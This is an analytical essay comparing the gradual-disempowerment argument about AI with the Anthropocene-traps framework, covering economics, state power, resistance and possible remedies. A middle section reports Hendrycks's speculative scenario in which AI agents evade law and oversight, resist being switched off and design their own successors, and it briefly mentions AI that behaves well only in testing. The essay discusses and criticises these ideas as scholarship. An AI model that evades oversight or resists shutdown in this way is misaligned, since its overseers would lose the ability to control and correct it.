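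Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing most people, which leaves most people with less influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. AI could also do the work of human police and soldiers, who might refuse orders, and help a government predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to write and interpret laws that few people could understand.

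Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, though it was one long before it found oil, and its government still taxes wages. Countries with strong institutions might therefore keep them for some time after revenue from AI starts to fund the government. But unlike Norway, a fully automated state would not need its workers.

### How one loss leads to another

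Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one of the three domains can damage another as easily as protect it. A government can regulate companies, for example, and voters can replace the government. But tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

A sensible remedy for the economic effects of AI can create a political problem. If AI replaces most workers and the government pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but their income is secure only as long as the government treats them well, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If it cuts the payments of people who protest, they have no wages to fall back on.

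The same links could also protect people. A critic of the paper asks in the discussion *Also very rough response* why three domains that now serve people reasonably well wouldn't keep each other doing so. The paper's best answer is that all three face the same pressure at once, because companies, creators and governments each gain by replacing people with AI. This shared pressure makes mutual protection less likely, but the answer doesn't show that the pressure is strong enough to overcome that protection.

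### No hostile AI, and no sudden jump

Humans could gradually lose influence through many separate decisions to use AI in place of people. A company replaces staff to cut costs, a ministry does it to shorten queues, and a lonely person downloads a companion. Each system may do what its owner asked, but the combined effect of these choices is harmful. This harm can build up through small improvements in AI, without any system turning against people. Most accounts of AI catastrophe do involve a system that turns against people, often after a rapid increase in its abilities.

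Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe because humanity would irrecoverably lose its potential, even if people lived no worse than they do today. They think it could also lead to extinction, since people might no longer be able to secure the large amounts of land, energy and other resources they need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more precisely defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Having very little influence in one particular year is therefore not enough to meet the definition.

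Whether a comfortable life without any control is a catastrophe depends on what a person values. Someone who cares mainly about health and happiness might accept it, at least if it were secure. But people without influence could not make it secure.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh gives a different account of slow AI risk in her work on decisive and accumulative existential risks. According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, she expects many less severe harms to build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

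Kasirzadeh describes institutions breaking down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think institutions might work very well but no longer serve people. The breakdown she describes would therefore produce more visible warnings, such as bank failures and successful attacks, while gradual disempowerment could look like a period of growth and good public services.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts portray society as far too passive. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it. But people who lose work or status often resist. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

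He expects AI to create opposing political groups. Some people's livelihoods will depend on AI companies, and others will have lost their jobs or independence to AI. Many in the second group will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers. Countries will also differ, because European labour protections, Chinese state control and American business interests push in different directions. This makes a single global slide into disempowerment less likely.

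Jedlička also introduces the "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI produce a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, so a widely believed prediction that humans will lose influence to AI might help prevent that loss.

The historical cases show that people resist, but not that resistance succeeds. The Luddites did not stop the power loom. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect and that suppressing them can strengthen those already in power. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

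A toy model, which comes from neither paper, shows how resistance could work for a long time and still fail. Let *h* be human influence, from 0 to 1. Competition wears it away at rate *c*, and people push back with strength *r*:

d*h*/d*t* = *rh*²(1 − *h*) − *ch*

The pushback grows with 1 − *h* because people who have lost more influence have more to complain about. It also grows with *h*² because, to push back, people need both influence of their own and allies with influence. Influence can hold steady where *rh*(1 − *h*) = *c*. The results below use *r* = 0.4.

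| Competitive pressure, *c* | Influence settles at | It falls to zero if it drops below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.084 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.096 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| More than 0.1 | 0 | Any level |

When the pressure rises by half, from 0.064 to 0.096, influence falls only from 0.8 to 0.6. A further 5% rise is enough to eliminate it. Reducing the pressure afterwards helps only if influence is still above the threshold in the last column.

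The numbers are arbitrary, but the model suggests that timing matters, because strikes and mass protests work best while companies and governments still need people. Jedlička's case is therefore stronger if people object early than if AI remains popular until it has replaced most workers and much of the police.

### Would AI that serves its users protect them?

AI could also help people defend their interests. If everyone had a competent and honest AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and suggest what to do. The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that, with such AI, a small number of people would probably end up with power. People would still own the companies and lead the governments, and they would have no reason to let AI push them aside.

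According to the post, people could own capital even if nobody earned wages, and their AI could invest it for them. Governments could also tax any money that AI systems earned for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on capital, citing English landowners who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and political connections but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Living on capital is also risky, because someone who lives only on investments loses everything if the state stops protecting her property, while a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage. One of the replies in *Also very rough response* adds that ordinary Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in leading AI companies that were still private. This restriction mostly helps investors who do have access, so it supports the post's prediction that a few humans will hold the power.

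The post predicts that consumers will stay in charge of culture because they decide what to pay for. It also predicts that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who do well. One of the paper's authors replies that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence what consumers ask for. The critic answers that humans will own the AI that produces the culture. That is true, but owners who compete for attention may still produce material they would not want for themselves, as publishers of clickbait already do.

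The dispute is sharpest over the state. The paper discusses whom a government's AI would be loyal to. If it serves the institution, leaders may end up approving decisions they no longer really make, as the British king approves laws today. If it serves the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, which many people would fight.

The comparison with kings is of limited help because, as another participant in the discussion points out, English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and a later king was deposed. Rulers usually notice and resist when someone is taking their power, and rulers with honest AI advisers would notice sooner.

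The critic also thinks that leaders could coordinate, since only a few countries and companies would matter and they would deal with each other repeatedly. According to the replies, coordination might still fail because leaders could disagree about how to divide the gains, and some might happily accept a century of wealth and power in return for handing everything to AI afterwards. People who refused such a deal would then have to compete with those who took it.

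The objection is strong against the claim that every human would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most would. Someone without shares or political office might be no better off under a few hundred powerful people than under AI. The post accepts that AI could concentrate power this way even if nobody tried to seize it.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. The post's guess is that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite successful technical alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite a much more pessimistic estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Neither estimate comes from a tested model.

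The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that better AI could help. This is a good reason to expect some correction, but only if people notice the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might lose control in steps so small that they don't detect the loss until they have given up their authority.

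### Attempts to model and measure the process

The largest measurement covers individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three kinds of risk: that a user would come to believe something false, hand a moral judgement to the AI, or let it make a decision that should reflect the user's own values.

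Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But if 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 800,000 such conversations a week. The risks were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users repeatedly asked for word-for-word romantic messages, and a few who sent them later regretted it because the messages didn't sound like their own words.

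Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations on which users gave feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more positively than the average conversation, which is worrying because companies use such ratings to train their models.

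The study mostly measures potential rather than actual harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. Two of its authors work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, and two others co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study also provides little direct evidence about the economy or the state. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of humans and AI may outcompete humans working alone, and that if the AI has distorted the humans' judgement, more of society's important work will fail to reflect what people value.

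They count a lost skill as disempowerment only if a person needs it to understand her situation or act on her values. Someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars has not lost control of her life.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skills mathematically. In the model, people switch abruptly from stable independence to dependence when AI capability passes about 0.85, and occasional AI failures help them keep their skills. The paper cites the fall in Polish doctors' detection of adenomas as evidence that unused skills decay, but the Norwegian trial found no such loss. There is also no obvious way to tell whether a real system is at 0.8 or 0.9. Even if the threshold is right, it concerns people's skills, and very skilled people can still have no influence.

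Other work describes how the loss might happen without estimating how likely it is. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control among six risks, classifies each by features such as whether anyone intends it, and maps the steps from hazard to harm. According to *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain in which people delegate to AI because it is more efficient than they are, lose their abilities as a result, and become less and less able to resist.

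To test the larger argument, researchers would need to measure influence over whole institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the complexity of new laws. Each measure could mislead on its own. For example, a chief executive who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would still count as a human decision-maker, while one who uses AI to carry out her own plan might appear to have given up control. A more direct test would be to measure how often people get their way when they disagree with the AI.

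## How do the two accounts differ on causes, harm and irreversibility?

Jørgensen and colleagues judge a practice by whether it damages human well-being, while Kulveit and colleagues care about whether people can still influence the institutions they live under. A future in which people are healthy and content but powerless could therefore be acceptable by the first standard and catastrophic by the second. The accounts also differ on what drives the process and why people might be unable to reverse it.

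### Common ground

In both accounts, individually sensible choices can together lead to a bad result. Kulveit and colleagues think people and institutions could disempower humanity by following local incentives. Jørgensen and colleagues describe actors caught on "local well-being peaks", where each would lose by changing course alone. A company that replaces its translators with AI because a rival has done so would fit either description.

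Both accounts also expect trouble in one system to spread to others, and expect people to lose control so slowly that they miss the early signs. When Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide a shift in economic power, they speak of "masking", which is also the framework's name for its third phase.

The traps paper came out more than a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, and neither cites the other. Both cite *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson's influential book on cultural evolution. The two groups seem to have reached similar conclusions without borrowing from each other, but they started from some of the same theory, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

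### What drives the process

In the traps framework, the main causes are selection between groups and the innovation loop, and both were at work long before AI. In the disempowerment argument, the main cause is that AI replaces people. The innovation loop can explain why someone invented the spam filter, but the spam filter replaced hardly any workers. Replacement explains why some inventions also change who has power.

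Competition matters in both accounts, and Kulveit and colleagues don't think AI created it. They cite MacInnes and colleagues, who conclude from research on rivalry between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". States that needed workers and soldiers often found it effective to educate people and keep them healthy. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI could end that need and so remove a limit on the harm from competition that already existed.

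Companies have other reasons to replace people. Each person takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Governments could change this last incentive, because it comes from tax and labour law.

The accounts describe different effects of competition between groups, and both can be right. In the framework, competition favours large societies that use more and more resources. Kulveit and colleagues see it as an imperfect protection, because cultures that badly harmed their own members tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others. Competition can push a society to look after its own people while it damages everyone else's environment.

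An invented example shows how AI could remove this protection. Two countries can each produce 100 units. The first spends 10 on its people's health and education. The second spends nothing on either, so its people produce only half as much as they could.

| Share of output that people produce | Left over in the caring country | Left over in the neglectful country |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 50 |
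| 50% | 90 | 75 |
| 20% | 90 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 95 |

If the country with more left over tends to win, competition protects people until they produce less than a fifth of output, and then it works against them. The example ignores migration and revolt, both of which would hurt the neglectful country. But it shows that competition could begin to threaten the people it once protected without becoming more intense.

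### Why global cooperation is hard to select for

In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) give the fullest defence of the framework's claim that global cooperation is unstable. They argue that groups with better collective ways of exploiting their environment, such as irrigation, grew and spread at the expense of others. Bigger groups could then develop more powerful methods. Group size has increased about a hundred million times over human evolution.

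Rules for looking after a resource usually come after the means of exploiting it. Whaling ships came before whaling treaties, for example, and a continent-wide law on air quality requires a continent-wide society to pass it. Problems such as climate change now require rules that cover the whole planet.

Selection could produce good global rules only if there were many global societies, so that those with bad rules failed and those with good ones spread. Waring and colleagues call this the population structure problem. Suppose each global society has a 10% chance of finding rules that keep its planet liveable. Among 100 inhabited planets, about ten would succeed, and their people could resettle the rest. With a single planet, there is a 90% chance of failure and no other society to learn from.

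Competition between smaller groups adds to the difficulty. It seems to have strengthened cooperation within rival gangs of lobster fishers in Maine, but it works against cooperation between groups. Waring and colleagues contrast a future in which societies voluntarily build global institutions with one in which they compete ever more directly for resources, perhaps to the point of war. They think selection favours the second and call it "the largest and final trap".

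The argument shows that people can't rely on selection to solve global problems, but they have other ways to solve them. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without any selection among planets. Waring and colleagues list the protocol among existing global environmental rules. They also acknowledge that their theory is untested and that current models of cultural evolution leave out foresight.

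Waring and colleagues barely mention AI, but their argument would apply to a global agreement to limit it. Any country that held back would risk falling behind, and no rival outside humanity would push countries to cooperate. A hostile AI might conceivably be that rival. In the disempowerment argument, however, the AI systems may be doing what their owners asked, so people would have no obvious enemy to unite against.

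### Does natural selection explain the spread of AI?

Waring and colleagues expect selection to work much faster on companies than on countries. There are about 200 countries, which they estimate last about 250 years each, and perhaps 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. This means that about one country and at least 15 million companies disappear each year. If companies that use AI survive more often than those that don't, selection could spread AI quickly.

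The closure of firms without AI can't explain much of the technology's spread so far. If closures alone had caused the rise from 18% to 22% in the Census survey of American firms, about 18 of the 82 non-users in every 100 firms would have had to close in eight months, while every user survived. If companies last ten years on average, only about 7% close in that time. New firms that used AI from the start may account for some of the rise, but most of it must come from existing firms that decided to adopt AI.

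Cultural evolution researchers already have terms for this difference. Richerson and colleagues separate "blind" forces, such as natural selection acting on culture, from "agentic" ones, such as learning and creativity, as Jørgensen and colleagues explain in their introduction to the journal issue on evolution and sustainability. A manager who adopts AI because she fears her competitors is responding to competition, but she chooses before selection has eliminated anyone. She could be wrong about the threat, and better information might change her mind, but it would not help once selection had put her out of business.

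Selection could also act on the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will, because AI systems vary and compete, and companies copy the successful ones. In a story he labels speculative, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught. The agents told not to get caught have more options, so they tend to do better. Human overseers check the agents carefully at first but stop after months without a problem. Agents that gain influence and avoid being switched off spread further, until AI systems design their own successors with little human influence.

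Hendrycks calls the traits that win in this story "selfish", in a broad sense of the word. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, since this reduces human control. An AI can therefore be selfish without wanting anything. The broad definition makes the prediction easier to fulfil, but a system that is selfish in this sense is not necessarily more likely to deceive its users.

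An agent that is willing to break the law does at least as well on average as a law-abiding one, as long as it judges the odds of being caught correctly, because it can obey the law whenever crime isn't worthwhile. Suppose it comes across illegal opportunities worth 10 or 30 units, and the fine is 50. If the authorities catch 30% of offences, the expected fine is 15, so the agent passes up the smaller opportunities and gains 15 on average from each of the larger ones. If they catch 60%, the expected fine rises to 30, so neither kind of opportunity is profitable and the agent loses its advantage.

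People could test AI systems and reject any that are willing to break the law, which would put such systems at a disadvantage. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar reply to Hendrycks, arguing that AI development resembles domestication. A farmer who breeds dogs picks the animals that behave well instead of leaving the outcome to natural selection. He doesn't breed from a dog that bites, however good it is at surviving.

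OpenAI's recent decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this view, since it was much like a breeder's decision to reject a dangerous dog. But domestication produces the traits people select, which may not be good for them. Breeders have produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe because buyers liked flat faces. Similarly, companies that train models on users' ratings may select for the kind of distorting conversations that users rated highly in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

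Domestication also requires the breeder to stay in charge of breeding. Developers don't have that control over open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can modify and redistribute, and they may hand more of the design of new models to AI. A breeder would also select an AI that behaves well only during testing. The comparison with domestication fits closed models that people test carefully before release. Hendrycks's argument would become much stronger if AI systems began to copy and modify themselves without supervision.

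The dispute matters less for the disempowerment argument, which doesn't depend on AI being selfish. An employer can replace her staff with a perfectly obedient system, and a government can use one to stop protests. Obedience might even speed up disempowerment, because people are more willing to hand work to a system they trust.

### Well-being or influence

Kulveit and colleagues cite many Indigenous cultures in North America to show how people could flourish and still lose influence. Modern tools help Indigenous artists produce more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence within the states they live in.

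Economic growth can make up for lost income but not for lost influence, because one group's share of the vote can grow only if another's shrinks.

Influence and well-being overlap when people need one to secure the other. They also overlap when people want influence for its own sake, because the framework's definition of well-being includes how able people feel to pursue their goals. People who want a say in how their country is run therefore lose well-being when they lose influence. Someone who mainly wants to raise a family and grow vegetables might feel just as able to do so as before.

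Subjective measures can also miss harm if AI systems produce most of a society's culture, because people may come to want only what the systems provide and then report that they are satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues imagine drugs and virtual worlds that make it easy to stay in pleasant states of mind. Objective measures of well-being would show any damage to health, but neither kind of measure would necessarily show that people had stopped wanting things they once cared about.

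Influence has its own weakness as a standard, because people can use it badly. A population with full control over its institutions can start a war or ruin its own farmland. Influence is most valuable as a way to correct mistakes, so someone can care a lot about keeping it without thinking that people will always use it well.

### Two ways of being unable to go back

The framework's mechanism for AI is permanence, meaning that everyone could agree to give AI up and still be unable to get rid of it. In the disempowerment argument, people lose the bargaining power they would need to change course. The systems might be easy to switch off, but the people who want them off can't make the people in charge do it.

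The second kind of irreversibility, people's loss of bargaining power, depends partly on the first, the permanence of the technology. If every AI system vanished tomorrow, companies and governments would need people again, and people would regain much of their bargaining power. But such a recovery is hard to keep when the technology is permanent. Workers who won a ban on AI in their industry would have to defend it indefinitely, because their employers could always bring AI back.

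A simple model shows how lost skills and lost influence can reinforce each other. Suppose some people would gain *B* from giving up an AI system and others would lose *L*. Let *w* be the first group's share of political influence. If each side's pull on the decision is its influence multiplied by what it has at stake, society gives up the system when

*wB* > (1 − *w*)*L*, or *w* > *L*/(*B* + *L*)

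With *B* = 100 and *L* = 20, the people who would gain need only about 17% of the influence. If skilled workers have left and the system's owners would bear the cost of replacing them, *L* rises to 80 and the people who would gain need 44%. A group with 30% would win in the first case and lose in the second, although society as a whole would still be better off without the system.

People have lost rights and property many times, but later recoveries offer little help in judging whether lost bargaining power could be permanent under a state that needed nobody. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes still needed people and tended to collapse if they couldn't meet people's basic needs.

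Jedlička, who doubts that disempowerment would spread worldwide, also points out that a single event can redirect a technology. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges. The Union victory helped a single gauge become the standard, even though companies had invested heavily in the others. This suggests that political upheaval can break an entrenched arrangement. But the single gauge was even harder to abandon than the mix it replaced, and the railways still needed people to run them.

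### AI and the biosphere

If AI had never existed, thirteen of the fourteen Anthropocene traps would remain, though some would be weaker. Most of the disempowerment argument would disappear, because companies and states would still need people, even if they sometimes acted against people's interests.

This difference arises partly because Jørgensen and colleagues wanted to explain a whole set of global crises, while Kulveit and colleagues wanted to explain how AI could lead to catastrophe without a sudden takeover. AI is one trap among fourteen, but it may deserve more than a fourteenth of the attention, because a single trap could do more damage than all the others together.

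The accounts differ most in how they treat the living world. Jørgensen and colleagues count a stable Earth system among the conditions for well-being, and they want people to improve their lives while protecting a biodiverse planet. Climate change has no real part in the disempowerment argument, where nature appears mainly as a supply of land, energy and raw materials that AI systems might outbid people for.

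Even so, Kulveit and colleagues cite one scenario that connects the two subjects. Andrew Critch, whose estimate of extinction risk is among the more pessimistic, thinks automated industries could become able to sustain an economy without people. Humanity might then die out through pollution, resource depletion or war. When an economy depends on people, there is some reason to preserve the clean air and working farmland they need. There would be much less reason to keep the planet fit for people or most other species if the economy depended only on machines, which need electricity and spare parts.

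| | Anthropocene traps | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Selection between groups, and innovations that create new problems | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state |
| Effect of competition | Favours larger societies that use more resources | Used to give institutions some reason to serve people, but with AI rewards replacing them |
| Harm | Lower well-being | Lost influence, even if people live comfortably |
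| Why AI is hard to reverse | The technology persists once invented | People lose the bargaining power to change course |
| Place of AI | One trap among fourteen | The central cause |
| Biosphere | A condition for human well-being | Mostly a source of scarce resources |

### Comfortable but powerless

Suppose AI systems run a country's courts, ministries and large companies. Everyone has a good home, excellent healthcare and plenty of free time. People still vote, but the result changes almost nothing, and they have no realistic way to regain control.

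For Kulveit and colleagues, this would be an existential catastrophe if it were global and permanent. By the framework's definition, the answer depends on how "well-being" is read:

- If well-being means health, security and contentment, nothing has gone wrong yet.
- If it includes the ability to pursue one's goals, the arrangement harms anyone whose goals involve changing society. A large enough number of such people would make it maladaptive.
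- If well-being has to be secure, the arrangement is risky for everyone, since nobody could object if the systems started to treat people worse.

The third reading probably fits the framework best. The framework's criteria include harm that researchers have only hypothesized, and comfort that people can't defend could plausibly end, so the country could count as a potential trap while its people were still happy. But if someone could guarantee the comfort forever, the framework would provide grounds for objecting only under the second reading, whereas Kulveit and colleagues would still consider the situation a catastrophe.

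### An AI economy that wrecks the climate

Suppose people stay firmly in charge. They own the AI systems, elect their governments and decide what the economy produces. They use AI to make far more of everything and power it with natural gas, and the climate becomes dangerously unstable.

This is clearly a trap under the framework, mostly because of overshoot and fossil fuel infrastructure. Whether it also belongs under technological autonomy is less clear, since the AI is doing what people asked but not what they need. The outcome would not surprise Waring and colleagues, who report that large companies with higher revenue tend to have higher emissions, and that countries with higher human development emit more carbon per person. They therefore suspect that competition favours emissions.

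The case doesn't count as disempowerment, because people could still change course, but Kulveit and colleagues could criticize it on other grounds. They expect AI to pursue an economy's existing harmful incentives more effectively, and they call an economy misaligned when it fails to provide what people want. By that definition, an economy that keeps destabilizing the climate when most people want it stable is misaligned even with humans in charge, though it may not be if people knowingly prefer cheap goods to a stable climate.

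It also matters whose well-being counts. Suppose the AI economy gives people 5 extra units of well-being a year for 30 years, and the damaged climate then deprives people of 2 units a year for 200 years. The people alive during the boom gain 150 units, and later generations lose 400. A survey in year 20 would show that life had improved. Researchers using the framework could still identify the harm at that point because it includes the environmental conditions on which well-being depends, but only if they count the well-being of future people.

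### A costly dependence that voters can end

Finally, suppose a national health service has come to rely on an AI system for diagnosis. The supplier has raised its price, and the system now costs 10 units a year and provides benefits worth 8. Returning to human diagnosis would cost 12 units, mostly to train doctors. Voters understand the problem and can elect a government that will fix it.

Going back would save 2 units a year, so it would pay for itself after six years. A government that faces an election in four years sees 8 units of savings against 12 of costs, and may leave the problem to its successor, which could reason the same way. The framework can describe this well as a combination of lost skills and short-termism. It requires only that a mechanism makes escape harder, not that escape is impossible, so the health service could be part of a trap if many countries were in the same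 position.

If the 8 units cover only medical results, the system does more harm than good. But if patients also value a quick answer at home at 3 units a year, the system does more good than harm and isn't maladaptive, no matter how hard it would be to give up.

The case doesn't meet the definition of disempowerment, because voters still have the power to end the dependence. Kulveit and colleagues might see it as an early stage, but only if the dependence also weakens that power. Jedlička expects people who depend on AI companies to form a political group, which could weaken it. Ten thousand employees of AI suppliers have a strong reason to vote against ending the dependence, while each of several million patients has only a weak reason to vote for ending it. The dependence could then last for decades in a working democracy, even though most voters would be better off without it.

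## What remedies do the two accounts offer, and do they fit AI?

Neither account offers a tested remedy for AI. Jørgensen and colleagues list general abilities that help a society change course, but don't apply them to AI. Kulveit and colleagues write about AI directly, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their advice is still specific enough to guide practical decisions, such as whether a public agency should automate its rulings on benefits, though the two accounts sometimes conflict on such decisions.

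### Five abilities for changing course

People can leave a trap by changing their practices on purpose. Jørgensen and colleagues call a society's capacity to do this "evolvability", a word biologists use for an organism's ability to evolve in response to new circumstances. They describe five aspects of it. The AI examples below don't come from their paper.

A society has to recognize traps and set goals for leaving them. Jørgensen and colleagues see the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as an encouraging start, but the goals have no clear order of priority and governments face no penalty for inaction. Countries can also mistake improvement for staying within a safe limit. A target for AI could lead to the same mistake. Suppose a government aims to cut the error rate of automated decisions from 5% to 4%. If it succeeds while the number of decisions doubles from one million to two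 million, wrong decisions still rise from 50,000 to 80,000.

The goals for measurement and foresight are still far off. Jørgensen and colleagues want better measures of well-being and of the natural and social conditions it depends on, because institutions still base their decisions mostly on conventional economic figures. For AI, this would mean measuring patients' health and doctors' unaided performance, as the colonoscopy studies did, and paying less attention to how much hospitals spend on software. Foresight is harder to act on, because doing so can mean giving up a system that still makes money.

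The third aspect is the capacity to reorganize and innovate. Jørgensen and colleagues think the World Bank and similar institutions have concentrated too much on GDP and need rebuilding. They also want new social practices and nature-based solutions, so that people don't rely only on material technology. For example, an office with too many applications to read could buy an AI system to read them, or it could shorten the form, which is also an innovation, without making the office depend on a new technology.

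Societies also need to prepare for surprises by keeping some variety and spare capacity, and by designing systems in parts that people can rearrange. A hospital might therefore buy diagnostic software from two suppliers. If each system fails on 1% of days and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If both suppliers built their products on the same underlying model, the two systems could fail together three or four days a year, and the second contract would add very little safety.

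Finally, people have to navigate conflict, through diplomacy and coalitions of companies and governments willing to move first. Jørgensen and colleagues also suggest a shared story in which the Earth is humanity's common friend and the hostility of outer space its common enemy. Such a story seems unlikely to help much with AI. A company deciding whether to hold back a model wants to know that its rivals will do the same, and inspections and penalties would reassure it more than a story would.

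The five aspects describe a society that is good at escaping traps, but give much less guidance on how a society without these abilities could acquire them. They also depend on people having the power to act on what they learn, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

### Which known capacities help?

Resilience researchers study how communities cope with shocks and sometimes remake themselves. In *Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis* (2026), Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues asked whether the capacities found in that research are adequate for the fourteen traps. Søgaard Jørgensen also led the work on the 2023 framework.

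They took 23 capacities from two earlier papers. Fourteen are adaptive and help a society keep going through change, for example by preserving the memory of past crises. The other nine are transformative and help a society change direction, for example by spreading a promising practice and then making it routine.

With 14 traps, this gives 322 pairs to assess. The researchers counted a capacity as addressing a trap if it could prevent or control the trap's development or effects. They counted a trap as threatening a capacity if it could undermine people's ability to use it. Where both were true, they called the relationship a coevolutionary race. Learning and disinformation have this relationship, because people who learn well are harder to deceive, but false information makes it harder to learn.

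In 46 pairs of a capacity and a trap, the capacity addressed the trap. Half of these pairs were races, in which the trap also threatened the capacity. Races made up 70% of the threats, which implies about 33 threats and about 56 pairs with a clear relationship of either kind, or 17% of all pairs. Ten traps threatened 18 of the capacities, including all nine transformative ones. Ten capacities could also help prevent traps in general.

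Globaia gives a total of 72 interacting pairs, but its entries for the individual traps add up to only 62, the 56 above plus six it calls ambiguous. The remaining ten may be the ten capacities that work against traps in general, but those aren't paired with a particular trap.

In the assessment, only one capacity directly addresses technological autonomy, compared with six for biosphere disconnect and none for overshoot. Globaia calls this capacity "selecting innovations", which means deciding collectively which innovations deserve investment and which would deepen a trap if they spread. According to Globaia, it also works against the other four technology traps, but the growth-for-growth trap threatens it. The threat makes sense, since an economy that rewards growth above all will tend to select whatever grows fastest.

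Selecting innovations suits AI best at an early stage. A health service can compare several diagnostic systems before buying one, and reject any that harm patients or that it could not later replace. Rejecting a system is much harder once the service depends on it. If technological autonomy is still in phase 2 or 3, many sectors still have time to select the systems they use, though it is too late to do this for open-weight models that are already public.

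The low count doesn't show that AI is almost impossible to control. Overshoot scored zero, even though burning less coal and oil would reduce it. The researchers counted only direct effects, and they listed general capacities rather than specific measures such as taxes and liability laws. Most of the capacities also come from studies of small or medium-sized cases, which may explain why they fit a global technology poorly.

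Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their work a rapid assessment. Two of them coded the pairs and wrote a short reason for each, a third reviewed the results, and the three settled disagreements by discussion. They worked mainly from published descriptions of the traps and capacities, so the scores reflect what a capacity could plausibly do. They don't report how often the coders agreed at first. A weak effect counts as much as a strong one, as in the earlier scoring of links between traps. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's news article about the study, *Beyond Iran* (2026), it remains uncertain whether these capacities are enough, particularly for complex and fast-changing technological systems.

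The broader conclusion, that societies need the capacity both to adapt and to transform, depends less on individual scores. If a hospital's software makes mistakes, training doctors to catch them is adaptation, and replacing the software or changing who controls it is transformation. If the hospital only trains its doctors, it may get better at tolerating a bad system, but if it switches the software off overnight, it may have nobody ready to do the work.

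### Remedies for lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence before trying to protect it. Besides the indicators described earlier, they suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular culture AI produces, and whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do. They also want early warnings that a loss in one domain is spreading to another, such as a growing role for AI in lobbying. A basic problem is that no society is known to serve its members well, so researchers lack a reference point. They also need a way to distinguish AI that helps people do what they want from AI that takes over their influence.

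Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidize human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Adopting them usually means giving up something valuable, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to get around them. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

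Strengthening human influence could remain effective for longer, because it might help people keep up with AI instead of holding AI back. The proposals include faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A delegate helps only if it is loyal and someone is obliged to listen to it. A tenant's delegate could write an excellent complaint in a second, but the landlord's system could reject it just as quickly. The delegate wouldn't restore the bargaining power people have when others need their work.

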